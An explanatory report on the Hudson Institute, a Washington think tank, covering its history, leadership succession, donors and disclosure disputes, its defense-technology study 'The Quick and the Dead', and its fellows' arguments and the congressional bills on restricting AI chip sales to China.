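# The Hudson Institute: its leadership and its work on AI, chips and competition with China

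## What is the Hudson Institute, who leads it and who pays for it?

The Hudson Institute is a conservative think tank in Washington, D.C., that works mainly on foreign policy and defense. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and two colleagues founded it in 1961. John P. Walters has been its president and chief executive since January 2021. Joel Scanlon, now executive vice president, will succeed him on 1 January 2027. In recent years several of Hudson's researchers have written about artificial intelligence, the chips it runs on and whether American companies should sell those chips to China.

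A think tank employs or hosts researchers, called fellows, who study public policy and present proposals to officials, legislators and the press. Senior and distinguished fellows rank higher, while adjunct and nonresident fellows are less closely attached and often have a main job elsewhere. Fellows write under their own names. According to Hudson Institute's *Institutional Integrity and Transparency*, a statement of its rules, the institute takes no position on particular matters of public policy and leaves its experts free to reach their own conclusions. A paper by a Hudson fellow therefore presents that fellow's view, which other fellows may not share.

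Much of the writing on AI concerns compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models. Most compute comes from specialized chips. Advanced AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, H200 and Blackwell lines, are processors that fall under US export rules because they are powerful enough for frontier AI work. Export controls legally limit the sale or transfer of sensitive goods and technology abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on chips.

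### From nuclear scenarios to foreign policy

Kahn was a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research organization with close ties to the US military. He became famous for his lectures on how a nuclear war might unfold. Princeton University Press published an expanded version of them in 1960 as *On Thermonuclear War*. The book caused a major controversy, and Kahn left RAND. On 20 July 1961 he set up the Hudson Institute in Croton-on-Hudson, New York, with Max Singer, a young lawyer who had also worked at RAND, and Oscar Ruebhausen, a New York attorney.

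Their characteristic method was scenario planning, in which an analyst describes several possible courses of events and works out where each policy option would lead in each one. Kahn applied this to "ladders of escalation", the steps by which a crisis could climb toward nuclear war, and the work helped Hudson win its first major contract, from the Pentagon's Office of Civil Defense. In a 1968 audit, the General Accounting Office found that one of Hudson's civil defense studies had added "nothing to the state of the art".

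Kahn wanted to work on more than defense. In 1962 he predicted that Japan would become the world's second-largest economy, and he built ties with Japanese politicians and companies that Hudson still has. When the Club of Rome warned in 1972 that population growth could end in global collapse, Hudson's researchers replied in *The Next 200 Years* that scientific and practical innovation would probably raise living standards instead.

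The institute was short of money in the 1970s, and Kahn died suddenly in 1983. The city of Indianapolis and the Lilly Endowment, a large Indiana foundation, then recruited the institute, which moved to Indianapolis in 1984. Under Mitch Daniels, Leslie Lenkowsky and Herbert London, it did a good deal of work on domestic policy, especially schools and welfare. Two of its members helped design Wisconsin's welfare-to-work program, a model for the federal welfare reform of 1996. Its emphasis shifted to international affairs after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its headquarters moved to Washington in June 2004. In 2024, national security accounted for 64% of spending and economics and domestic policy for 17%, according to Hudson Institute's *2024 Annual Report*.

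### Weinstein, Walters and Scanlon

Kenneth Weinstein, a political theorist with a Harvard doctorate, ran Hudson's Washington office before the headquarters moved there. He became chief executive in 2005, was also president for about the last ten years of his term, and stepped down in January 2021. The annual budget nearly tripled under him, to $20 million. His recruits included Michael Pillsbury, a China specialist, and Nadia Schadlow, who had worked on national security strategy in the first Trump White House. On 4 October 2018, Vice President Mike Pence gave a major speech at Hudson setting out the administration's harder line toward China. Giving the speech there publicly linked Hudson to that policy, but does not show that its fellows had shaped it.

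In 2020 President Trump nominated Weinstein as ambassador to Japan. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved him unanimously, but the full Senate never voted and the nomination lapsed. He remains at Hudson, where he holds the Japan Chair and leads its work on the US–Japan alliance.

Walters directed the White House Office of National Drug Control Policy under George W. Bush, from December 2001 to January 2009. He was Hudson's chief operating officer from 2009 through 2020 and oversaw its research staff and operations, according to *John Walters (JMCD '74) Named President and CEO of Hudson Institute*, a notice from James Madison College, where he studied.

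China became more prominent in Hudson's work during Walters's presidency. Mike Pompeo, Trump's former secretary of state, joined in 2021, and in May 2022 Hudson opened a China Center with Pompeo as chair of its advisory board. On 30 March 2023 Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, accepted an award at a Hudson event. China's Foreign Ministry responded by sanctioning the institute, Walters and Sarah May Stern, who has chaired Hudson's board of trustees since 2012. Russia's government put Hudson on its list of "undesirable" organizations in September 2023.

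Walters has also drawn Hudson closer to the technology industry. In a letter to supporters in Hudson Institute's *Hudson Insider* (2026), he wrote that Hudson had argued for more than 60 years that American global leadership depends on technological leadership. This general belief doesn't settle most of the practical questions fellows write about, such as which chips the government should let companies export. But it does show the limits of Hudson's rule against institutional positions, which covers only "particular matters" of policy. Walters also counted a record 84 research reports and memos in 2025.

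Hudson's access to the government has also grown. Stern and Walters wrote in Hudson's *Annual Report 2025* that several colleagues had joined the second Trump administration, including at the State Department, the National Security Council and the Department of War. Hudson also hosted Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, in 2025.

The board named Scanlon the next president on 15 June 2026. He began his Washington career as a research assistant to the columnist Charles Krauthammer, served in the Bush White House as deputy assistant to the president and director of strategic initiatives, and joined Hudson in 2014. In the announcement from the Hudson Institute (2026), Stern credited him with "a clear vision for Hudson's next chapter", but neither she nor Scanlon described that vision. Scanlon said only that he wanted to build on what Hudson already had and expand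 its influence on debates about the main challenges facing America and its allies, and he did not mention AI or China.

According to the Hudson Institute, Scanlon recently interviewed Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, about the global AI race and Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on supply chains for AI and chips. The institute also listed him as a speaker at its conference on AI and national security on 2 November 2026, whose program included open models and US–China military competition. He is clearly familiar with the subject, but these events don't show what research he plans for the institute, and he has yet to take office.

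### "Neoconservative" and "conservative"

Writers disagree about what to call Hudson. "Neoconservative" usually refers to a strand of the American right that favors using US power, including military force, to defend and spread democracy. *The New York Times* called Hudson "a center of neoconservative thinking" in a 2004 article that quoted Weinstein, then Hudson's chief operating officer, as saying "we neoconservatives". Ben Wattenberg, a senior fellow, used the word for the institute in 2008. So did reporters at Reuters in 2007, *The Washington Post* in 2019 and 2020, *The Globe and Mail* in 2023 and the *Financial Times* in June 2026.

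Others simply call Hudson "conservative", including *The Wall Street Journal* in 2013 and, more recently, Jewish Insider's *Hudson Institute names Joel Scanlon as new president and CEO*. The Jewish Insider article places Hudson close to the Republican Party's hawkish, more interventionist wing and contrasts it with the Heritage Foundation, a larger conservative think tank that has recently taken a more isolationist approach. Hudson describes itself as nonpartisan. Its employees gave $128,893 to federal campaigns in the 2022 election cycle, most of it to Republicans. A major recipient was Liz Cheney, by then one of Trump's leading opponents in the party.

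"Conservative" is the safer general term for Hudson today. The older label, "neoconservative", is still useful for describing its foreign policy tradition, but is of little use for AI regulation, on which neoconservatives have no settled doctrine.

### Revenue and donors

The Hudson Institute reported revenue of $32.9 million and spending of $26.7 million in 2024. Investments produced 44% of the revenue, while individuals gave 24%, foundations 17%, corporations 15% and governments 1%. Gifts and grants totaled roughly $18.5 million, including about $5 million from corporations, and would not have covered the institute's costs without investment income. Its endowment stood at $93.6 million in 2024, up from $68.7 million in 2020.

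The tax filing for the same year shows a deficit instead of a surplus, with revenue of $22.7 million and expenses of $26.4 million, according to *Hudson Institute Inc*, a page in the news organization ProPublica's database of nonprofit filings. The figures probably differ because nonprofits leave unrealized investment gains (increases in the value of assets they have not sold) out of revenue on the tax form.

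Hudson publishes the names of donors in bands. The table shows the technology companies, defense companies and foreign public bodies that matter most here.

| Gift in 2024 | Technology | Defense | Foreign public bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 or more | Qualcomm, Meta, Ericsson, NEC | Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Boeing, General Dynamics | Taiwan's representative office, Japan External Trade Organization, Estonia's embassy |
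| $20,000–49,999 | Palantir, Tokyo Electron, Hitachi | Epirus | Japan's Foreign Ministry |
| $5,000–19,999 | Mitsubishi Electric | Huntington Ingalls, American Rheinmetall | None |

Qualcomm designs chips, and Tokyo Electron makes the machines used to manufacture them. Both do substantial business in China, so broad controls on technology sales could cost them revenue. Nvidia, the main seller of advanced AI chips, is not on the list, nor are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Microsoft. On this evidence, the companies with the most direct stake in AI policy were not significant named donors to Hudson in 2024.

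Hudson's 2024 donor list may be incomplete. The institute promises to identify the sources and levels of all outside revenue each year, with rare exceptions for donors who prefer to stay anonymous. But according to Grantable's *Hudson Institute Inc*, a compilation of tax filings, its largest foundation funder between 2022 and 2024 was Good Ventures, which gave $6.55 million in three grants. The Smith Richardson Foundation gave another $1.9 million. Neither is on the 2024 list. Accounting may explain why, since a nonprofit can record a grant in a different year from the one in which the money arrives, or account separately for money meant for a project it hosts.

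Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, is a major funder of research on AI safety. In 2023 it gave Hudson $2.6 million for the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, according to Granted AI's *Hudson Institute Inc*, another compilation of filings. That grant is not evidence that the foundation was paying for Hudson's work on AI.

Donors on Hudson's Chairman's Advisory Board, which is for individuals, and its Corporate Advisory Council also attend off-the-record briefings every two months. In 2024 they heard from fellows and serving senators, including Tom Cotton and Bill Hagerty. Hudson refuses money from non-democratic governments and their citizens, but it accepts grants and contracts from the US government and support from democratic allies.

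### The ties to Palantir

Hudson's closest tie to an AI company is to Palantir, which sells data analysis and AI software to armies, intelligence agencies and businesses. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, joined Hudson's board of trustees in 2024. The board, which had 14 members at the time, oversees the institute's governance and priorities. Mike Gallagher became a distinguished fellow at Hudson the same year, while serving as Palantir's head of defense. He is a former Republican congressman and was the first chairman of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

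Hudson gave its highest honor, the Herman Kahn Award, to Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, at a gala on 11 November 2025 where Sankar also spoke, according to the Hudson Institute (2025). Walters later wrote in his letter to supporters that few people had done more than Karp to advance Hudson's mission. For the 2026 award, Hudson chose another person close to the institute, Ken Griffin, who founded the investment firm Citadel and was among Hudson's larger donors in 2024.

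Palantir gave Hudson less than $50,000 in 2024, under 0.2% of the institute's revenue, although Sankar personally gave $50,000 or more. The personal ties probably matter more than the money. One Palantir executive helps govern the institute and another writes under its name, while their employer stands to gain when the Pentagon buys more software. Readers of Gallagher's work on defense technology should know about his job, which Hudson states in the 2024 report.

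### Disclosure disputes

Journalists have questioned several times whether Hudson tells readers enough about who paid for its work. In 2006 *BusinessWeek* reported that the agricultural company Monsanto had paid $60,000 through Hudson to support a book by Hudson fellow Michael Fumento. Weinstein said he was unsure whether anyone should have disclosed the payment.

The clearest case concerns Huntington Ingalls, the shipbuilder that makes the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. *The New York Times* reported in 2016 that a former naval officer had been paid through Hudson for an analysis that argued for more carrier funding. The analysis went to the House Armed Services Committee without disclosing that Huntington Ingalls had helped pay for it. Hudson called the omission a "mistake".

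Taiwan's representative office in the United States, its de facto embassy, gave Hudson more than $100,000 in 2018. *The American Prospect* found that Hudson researchers who argued for closer US–Taiwan ties had not mentioned this funding in the articles the magazine examined. In 2021 *The Intercept* reported that Hudson had received about $2.24 million from US defense contractors since 2019, as well as a Pentagon contract for a report on aircraft defense. Ben Freeman of the Center for International Policy, a think tank critical of high military spending, said that taking such money while calling for larger Pentagon budgets was a conflict of interest that Hudson should disclose.

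The Hudson Institute names its donors once a year in its annual report, and its published rules state that it accepts gifts with no understanding that they predetermine the outcome of its work. An annual list is a weaker form of disclosure than naming donors in the paper itself, because someone reading an article on Taiwan, or a member of Congress reading a carrier study, is unlikely to look up the report.

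Huntington Ingalls helped pay for a study that supported its commercial interest, and lawmakers did not know about the funding. That is good reason to discount the study, though it does not prove that the money changed its conclusions. It is harder to tell whether the Taiwanese and defense industry gifts influenced fellows' conclusions. Donors often choose institutions whose researchers already agree with them, and a hawkish institute would attract defense companies even if its fellows never changed their work to please them. None of the four press reports documents a fellow who reversed a view after a gift, and none concerns AI or chips. Hudson's donors have differing interests on those subjects, and fellows who want tighter controls on technology sales to China are arguing against the likely commercial interest of Qualcomm and Tokyo Electron.

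## Which centers and fellows work on AI, chips and defense technology?

Hudson has no center devoted to AI. In autumn 2026, its website's main menu listed six programs: the defense technology center, the China Center, the Japan Chair, an energy initiative, and centers on the Middle East and on Europe and Eurasia. The names of smaller programs appear in the titles of the people who run them, and none of those titles mentions AI either.

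The work is instead spread among fellows, most of whom also cover other subjects. Patrick Cronin, who holds the Asia-Pacific Security Chair, moderated a panel at Hudson's conference *America's AI Challenge* on 19 November 2025. The panel discussed whether the United States can spread AI through its economy faster than China. Jason Hsu covered specialized AI, Michael Sobolik covered China's use of AI for political control, and Timothy Walton covered AI on the battlefield. Other fellows write about AI occasionally. Thomas Duesterberg, who works on trade and the global economy, published an article in September 2026 on China's main weakness in AI.

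| Program | Led by | Connection to AI and chips |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Defense Concepts and Technology | Bryan Clark | Military software, autonomous weapons, AI on the battlefield |
| China Center | Miles Yu | Chinese strategy and the US response, with AI as one topic among many |
| Japan Chair | Kenneth Weinstein | US–Japan cooperation on chips and AI |
| Forum for Intellectual Property | Adam Mossoff | Patents and copyright |
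| Center for the Economics of the Internet | Harold Furchtgott-Roth | Telecommunications and radio spectrum |

### The Center for Defense Concepts and Technology

Most of Hudson's work on military technology comes from this center. The launch notice, *Hudson Launches New Center for Defense Concepts and Technology*, gives Walters's title as chief operating officer, so the center opened in 2020 at the latest. Clark, a former Navy submariner, has led it from the start. Walton and Dan Patt joined him at the launch, and both are now senior fellows there.

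The founders argued that American forces could no longer rely on wearing an enemy down, because China and several regional powers had better weapons than before and would be fighting close to home. They said the United States would instead need "maneuver warfare and decision superiority", or roughly, outmaneuvering the enemy and making better decisions faster. According to the notice, tools for handling information will matter to militaries in this century as much as physics and chemistry did in the last.

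The center's first advisers included Christian Brose of Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, and Tony Ierardi, a retired general at the defense software company Rebellion Defense. Such companies gain if the Pentagon spends more on software and autonomous systems, as the center's fellows tend to recommend.

In March 2022 Clark and Patt criticized JADC2, the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all the military services. Their report, as summarized in Hudson's newsletter *Weekend Reads*, said the Pentagon relied too much on central decisions and on solutions meant to work everywhere. They wanted the immediate problems of commanders in the field to drive the design. In February 2026 Walton and Patt published a report on how to redesign the Air Force.

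### A worked case: *The Quick and the Dead*

The center set out its ideas most fully in *The Quick and the Dead*, by Clark, Ian Crone (a nonresident fellow at the center) and Patt, published on 16 March 2026. It argues that a military can win decisively against a better-armed enemy if it changes faster from one engagement to the next. The next month, in the episode *Adaptation as Advantage in Modern Warfare* of the podcast From the Crow's Nest, Clark said that the work had taken about a year and that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had participated.

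The argument begins with the spread of technology since the 1991 Gulf War, when the United States had guided weapons and data networks that Iraq could not match. Every military now has some version of them, and cloud computing, AI, digital manufacturing and cheap sensors are available around the world. Clark and colleagues compare this with railroads, which every major European power had by the late nineteenth century. They credit only Prussia with organizing itself to exploit railroads in war, which helped it win the wars of German unification. They expect the next advantage to go to the country that best organizes its use of widely available technology.

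They call their method "Adaptation in Contact". Fighting and intelligence collection generate data about what the enemy is doing. Engineers and operators use the data to revise software, tactics or equipment. The military then checks the changes and sends them to its forces before the enemy can react, and the next encounter generates new data.

Their main example is Ukraine's use of sea drones. After each attack, Ukrainian teams studied the data the drones sent back, then changed the hulls, the payloads and the degree of autonomy. A small force kept Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of open water and destroyed ships inside defended ports. Ukraine gained more from improving the drones between attacks than from making quick decisions during them. This emphasis on improvement is a shift from the center's founding interest in decision superiority. A tested change can help the whole force, while a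 clever decision in battle helps the unit that made it until the enemy finds a countermeasure.

AI has a supporting role here. Suppose a model finds a better way to jam an enemy radio in ten minutes, but approving and installing the change takes six months. The model has saved almost no time. Clark and colleagues therefore want the Pentagon to fix the slow steps around AI, and they identify three causes of delay:

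- The people who fight are separated from those who buy equipment.
- Legal and organizational walls separate military operations from intelligence.
- Budgets depend on predictions of what forces will need. Clark said a budget takes effect about three years after officials start to build it.

Their remedy is a set of "digital rails", the modern counterpart of Prussia's railroads. Data pipelines would carry raw information from operations to engineers, simulations would test proposed changes, and secure channels would deliver approved updates to the front within hours. They advise giving each mission its own loop, with only a few services shared between missions, instead of building one central system, so that the slowest program could not hold up the rest.

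In the interview, Clark said he wants much more testing done in simulation, because a new idea is useless while it waits for a place on a test range. He would give each region some forces tailored to its enemies, and contractors might own and operate the equipment that changes fastest. He also said the United States could learn before a war by watching how China responds to American moves short of combat, and could stage some of those moves to mislead Chinese planners.

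The main difficulty is that the enemy adapts too. Clark said that the war in Ukraine had reached a stalemate partly because Russia had learned to keep up. He also said that the spread of technology makes decisive results hard to achieve, and noted that Iran could still close the Strait of Hormuz after weeks of American bombing. These remarks are hard to reconcile with the report's promise of decisive victory, or with its claim that the first military to build the right infrastructure could gain a "potentially insurmountable advantage". If the components are on sale everywhere, rivals can build that infrastructure too. Prussia's lead in mobilizing by rail did not last either, since the other continental powers had detailed plans for it by 1914.

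Clark argues that the United States leads China in AI, software development and simulation. He thinks China has built its forces to defeat the way it expects the United States to fight, and has no good alternative if that changes. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, a 2026 article from the US Army War College, argues, however, that American purchasing processes cannot match the pace at which China already adapts by drawing on civilian industry. If that is right, the case for reform is stronger, but China is also more likely to win a contest to adapt faster.

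Fast updates also spread mistakes quickly. If China staged misleading moves, a system that changes a whole force within hours would spread the wrong lesson before anyone noticed. The Modern War Institute's *Modern War Journal* (2026), from the US Military Academy at West Point, contains a general warning that "speed absent judgment creates strategic risk". Clark and colleagues require validation before a change goes out, but a simulation tests it only against the enemy its designers have imagined. Clark also accepted that relying on commercial data centers and software could make them targets in a war.

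The Black Sea campaign is good evidence that a slow military can waste a superior arsenal, which is a modest version of the thesis. It is weaker evidence that fast adaptation wins wars, because the same war has reached a stalemate on land.

### The other programs

Miles Yu has directed the China Center since it opened in 2022. He advised Pompeo on China at the State Department and is a professor at the US Naval Academy. Hudson Institute's *Miles Yu* lists his specialties as Chinese military and strategic culture, military and diplomatic history, and US policy toward China. He hosts the center's weekly podcast, *China Insider*.

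The Hudson Institute's staff directory did not list Pompeo, the first chair of the center's advisory board, in September 2026, though it listed H.R. McMaster, who chairs the Japan Chair's advisory board. The directory also leaves out at least one current fellow, so Pompeo's absence does not prove that he has left.

The Japan Chair deals with chips more directly. William Chou, its deputy director, works on trade, investment and economic security. On 10 September 2026 he hosted a conference on US–Japan partnerships in semiconductors and AI. The speakers included Arvind Krishna of IBM, Atsuyoshi Koike of the Japanese chipmaker Rapidus, and Bill Guidera, a deputy under secretary at the Commerce Department.

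Nadia Schadlow and the historian Arthur Herman chaired a bipartisan group on industries that matter for defense. Hudson Institute's *Hamilton Commission on Securing America's National Security Innovation Base* lists lithium-ion batteries, semiconductors and advanced composite materials as the group's first topics. The group aimed to reduce American dependence on foreign suppliers through domestic manufacturing and more secure supply chains. Its members included Gallagher, who was still in Congress, the Democratic representative Stephanie Murphy, and executives, academics and former officials.

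Schadlow's recent work is mostly about munitions and the defense industry. Herman now has a post at the Civitas Institute, a think tank in Texas. Its *Arthur Herman* still describes him as a Hudson senior fellow, but he is missing from Hudson's September directory.

The intellectual property and internet programs have so far played only a small part in Hudson's work on AI, though they could address questions such as whether developers may train models on copyrighted work. The latest publications the directory lists for their staff concern drug patents, library e-books and European corporate reporting rules, and the internet center's event in September 2026 was about transferring federally held radio spectrum to other users. Nathan Simington, a former member of the Federal Communications Commission, is a visiting fellow at the internet center.

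### The fellows on AI and chips

David Feith has the most direct government experience of technology policy. He spent about seven years at *The Wall Street Journal*, partly in Hong Kong, before joining the first Trump administration as a deputy assistant secretary of state for East Asia and the Pacific. In the second, he was senior director for technology and national security on the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. His Hudson biography lists AI and export controls among his specialties. He is also an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a centrist think tank in Washington, and has consulted for financial and corporate clients, whom the biography does not name.

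Jason Hsu worked on defense, technology and trade as a member of Taiwan's parliament from 2016 to 2020. He later led a team at Yale Law School that designed a war game about a blockade of Taiwan. *Jason Hsu Bio* (2026), posted by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, says the game focused on "gray-zone" warfare, meaning hostile acts short of open war. In 2024, he was a visiting fellow at Hudson and a senior policy adviser at the AI company Liquid AI, according to an older version of Hudson Institute's *Jason Hsu*. He is now a senior fellow at Hudson, which has scheduled him to moderate an event on American and allied leadership in semiconductors on 7 December 2026.

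Bill Drexel, a senior fellow, works on US–India relations and AI competition with China. He previously worked at CNAS, the United Nations and the American Enterprise Institute, another conservative think tank. According to AI Frontiers' *Bill Drexel*, he has done investigative research in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the government keeps Uyghurs under intense surveillance.

Michael Sobolik, a former aide to the Republican senator Ted Cruz, works on China policy. Hudson's page for a June 2026 event lists him as a nonresident senior fellow, although the September directory listed him as a senior fellow. Nury Turkel, a Uyghur American lawyer and former chair of the US Commission on International Religious Freedom, has left Hudson. His work on technology and repression as a senior fellow is still part of the institute's record on chips.

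### How the work reaches the government

Hudson's fellows testify to Congress, and its September directory lists Feith's testimony *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*. Hudson also invites officials to its events, as it did with Krishnan in 2025. In October of that year, Feith interviewed John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Scanlon interviewed Helberg about Pax Silica on 29 January 2026. On 12 June, Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, came to talk with Clark and Patt about bringing AI to the battlefield, according to the page of Hudson's Center for Defense Concepts and Technology.

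On 25 June 2026, Senator Jim Banks and Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, discussed export controls with Sobolik. Sobolik asked them to answer a common industry argument, that lost sales would leave American companies with less money for research, according to the transcript in Hudson Institute's *Securing America's AI Advantage* (2026). Both men defended chip bills they were already promoting. Banks said that Hudson writes about the link between economic and national security more than anyone, but neither man credited a Hudson paper with changing a bill.

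Feith and Simington came to Hudson from federal posts, as Yu and Pompeo had before them. Nick Snyder, now a nonresident senior fellow, advised Vice President Pence on Asia and held several posts at the State Department. Several Hudson staff joined the second Trump administration.

These moves give fellows contacts and inside knowledge, and give officials colleagues they already trust. They can also make the institute look more influential than it is. For example, the policies Feith worked on at the National Security Council were the administration's, and he worked on them before he came to Hudson.

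In his 2026 letter to supporters, Walters wrote that Hudson's experts had anticipated the challenges of Trump's first year back in office and so had "a major impact on policy". Correct predictions don't show that Hudson influenced the decisions, however. His most specific example is that Chou and Sobolik worked with Representative Rob Wittman to strengthen the SECURE Minerals Act, a bill meant to end dependence on adversaries for critical minerals. Walters does not say what they changed, and the bill is not about AI or chips.

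The defense center has the better case for influence. DARPA took part in its study, and Bryan Clark said in April 2026 that he and his colleagues were working with the Pentagon on what to invest in next. He also described changes already under way that fit the report's advice, such as letting senior purchasing officials move money between programs. In a column listed on his GovExec author page, he presented the Pentagon's reforms as a sign that it recognizes adaptability matters more than performance.

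But others were making the same argument before Hudson's report came out. *Offset X Evolved* (2025), by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and security, stated that "the fastest learner, iterator, and adaptor wins". Anyone in the Pentagon who followed the war in Ukraine could have drawn the same conclusion. Stronger evidence of Hudson's influence would be a budget request that funds the digital rails and cites the study, or an official who says the study changed a decision.

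## What do Hudson fellows argue about selling chips to China, and does the case hold?

On 11 June 2026, David Feith told the Senate Banking Committee that too much American computing power was reaching China. He argued in his written testimony, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), that computing power is likely to decide the AI race, and that the United States and its allies have far more of it than China but will keep that lead only if export controls hold. He agreed with the Trump administration's stated goal of keeping the most advanced chips out of China, but thought it had let the rules and their enforcement drift. He asked the Senate to pass six bills. Congressional leaders have since agreed to put three of them into the annual defense bill.

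### The American lead in compute

Feith accepts that China has excellent engineers, plenty of energy and a government that can direct resources to strategic industries. He thinks compute matters more, because a developer with more of it can train larger models, run more experiments and deploy more powerful systems.

His figures cover the quality and quantity of the chips. For quality, he relies on Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank. McGuire estimated in December 2025 that Nvidia's leading AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from the Chinese company Huawei, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027.

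On quantity, Feith uses 2026 estimates from the Institute for Progress, a technology policy think tank. The United States would produce about 6.89 million "B300-equivalents", the number of Nvidia B300 chips that would supply the same computing power. Huawei would produce between 62,000 and 160,000, or 0.9% to 2.3% of the American total. Even from the top of that range, Huawei's output would have to grow more than fortyfold to match the American figure, though the comparison leaves out China's other chip companies.

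However, China can use more compute than it makes. Feith cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025. The median estimate is about 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total compute, but the range is so wide that this share is very uncertain. Smuggling estimates also leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Production figures alone therefore exaggerate the American lead, though it is large on any of these estimates.

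It is less certain that this lead will decide the race. As evidence that it will, Feith cites public statements by leaders at Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies that limited access to advanced chips is the major constraint on their ambitions. These statements show that the shortage hurts, but engineers may still find ways around part of it. Feith supports his claim that Huawei's latest chip trails an Nvidia model from 2022 with a newsletter article titled "Inside the Chinese AI Labs Where America's AI Controls Created Its Toughest Competition", which suggests a much less favorable view of the controls than his own.

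### The gaps in the controls

The administration's policy on direct sales has changed several times. In April 2025 it blocked exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China that is useful for running AI models on a large scale. It allowed them again in July, and in December it also approved sales of the H200, which is less advanced than Nvidia's Blackwell chips but far better than anything China can make in quantity. The Commerce Department then set fairly strict license terms, and China had received no H200s by April 2026. Feith thought this might be due as much to Beijing's reluctance as to American caution. Some Chinese officials may want the country's AI labs to rely on Huawei, while others may be holding out for Blackwells.

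Feith thinks chipmaking equipment may matter most. Finished chips give China compute today, but the equipment would let it make its own chips for years. China still buys large amounts of equipment from Dutch and Japanese suppliers and from American companies that export from offshore sites. If American companies alone stop selling, their foreign competitors can take the orders.

On smuggling, Feith cited a March 2026 federal indictment of a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege a $2.5 billion scheme to move servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. Feith said the Commerce Department had apparently added no companies in response to its Entity List of foreign organizations that need a license to receive controlled US goods. The number of new names in 2026 was on track to be the lowest in a decade. In 2025 the department had tried to extend the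 restrictions automatically to any company at least half owned by a listed one, but the administration shelved that rule after Beijing threatened retaliation. A listed company can therefore still buy through an unlisted subsidiary.

Another gap seems to have opened by accident. From 2022, American rules covered sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, wherever the companies were located. In January 2025 the Biden administration folded those rules into its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration stopped enforcing that system in May 2025 without formally replacing it. Feith said that, as a result, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore could apparently buy servers full of Blackwell chips, although President Trump had repeatedly said that Chinese buyers would get none. On 31 May 2026 BIS stated that such sales do need a license.

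The last two gaps involve no shipment to China. With remote access, a Chinese company rents chips through the cloud while the chips stay in Malaysia, the Middle East or Virginia. With distillation, a developer sends a powerful AI model many queries, records the answers and uses them to train a competing model to imitate it. Feith calls distillation mass theft of intellectual property. He said the White House had described the problem in an April memo but done nothing to stop it. Distillation also weakens his first premise, since a lab that can copy abilities from a rival's model needs less compute to keep up.

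| Gap | Bill that Feith backs | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct chip sales | AI Overwatch Act | In the planned defense package |
| Smuggling | Chip Security Act | In the planned defense package |
| Chipmaking equipment | MATCH Act | In the planned defense package, with softer terms on servicing |
| Remote access | Remote Access Security Act | Not in the package as a separate bill, but the Overwatch Act now covers the subject, as does a November rule |
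| Distillation | Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Not among the three bills in the package |
| Chinese equipment in subsidized US chip factories | Chip EQUIP Act | Not among the three bills in the package |
| Entity List | None; he wants Congress to question Commerce | Still up to Commerce |
| Overseas subsidiaries | None; he wants an account of what was shipped | BIS guidance in May, then the November rule |

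### The bills in Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 and the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0 in March, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports them. Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed the three bills now in the package. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December. He was the last lawmaker whose agreement the sponsors needed.

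*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the latest terms of three bills. The Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act would give allied governments 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking equipment. Negotiators dropped an outright ban on servicing restricted machines already in China, so companies such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML could still service them with American permission.

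These terms fall short of what Feith wanted. He asked for a durable strategy, but Congress could let an 18-month ban lapse. Continued servicing would also help Chinese factories keep their existing machines running, which matters if equipment is the most important gap.

None of this is law yet. In December 2025 negotiators were about to leave a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, out of the previous defense bill even though the Senate had passed it, Nextgov reported in *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). Nvidia had opposed the act. This year Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the chip measures will pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

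### The November rule

The administration acted on remote access before Congress did. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a company needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the center will provide a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly what 760 H100s provide. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, adds that the limit covers linked data centers as well as single sites. A Chinese customer therefore can't avoid the limit by spreading its work across smaller, linked data centers.

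The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. Stan explained in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) that the rule formally ends the Diffusion Rule and tightens checks on factories that make advanced chips for designers in the affected countries. In June, Feith had warned that Chinese companies might be able to order such chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC or from Samsung.

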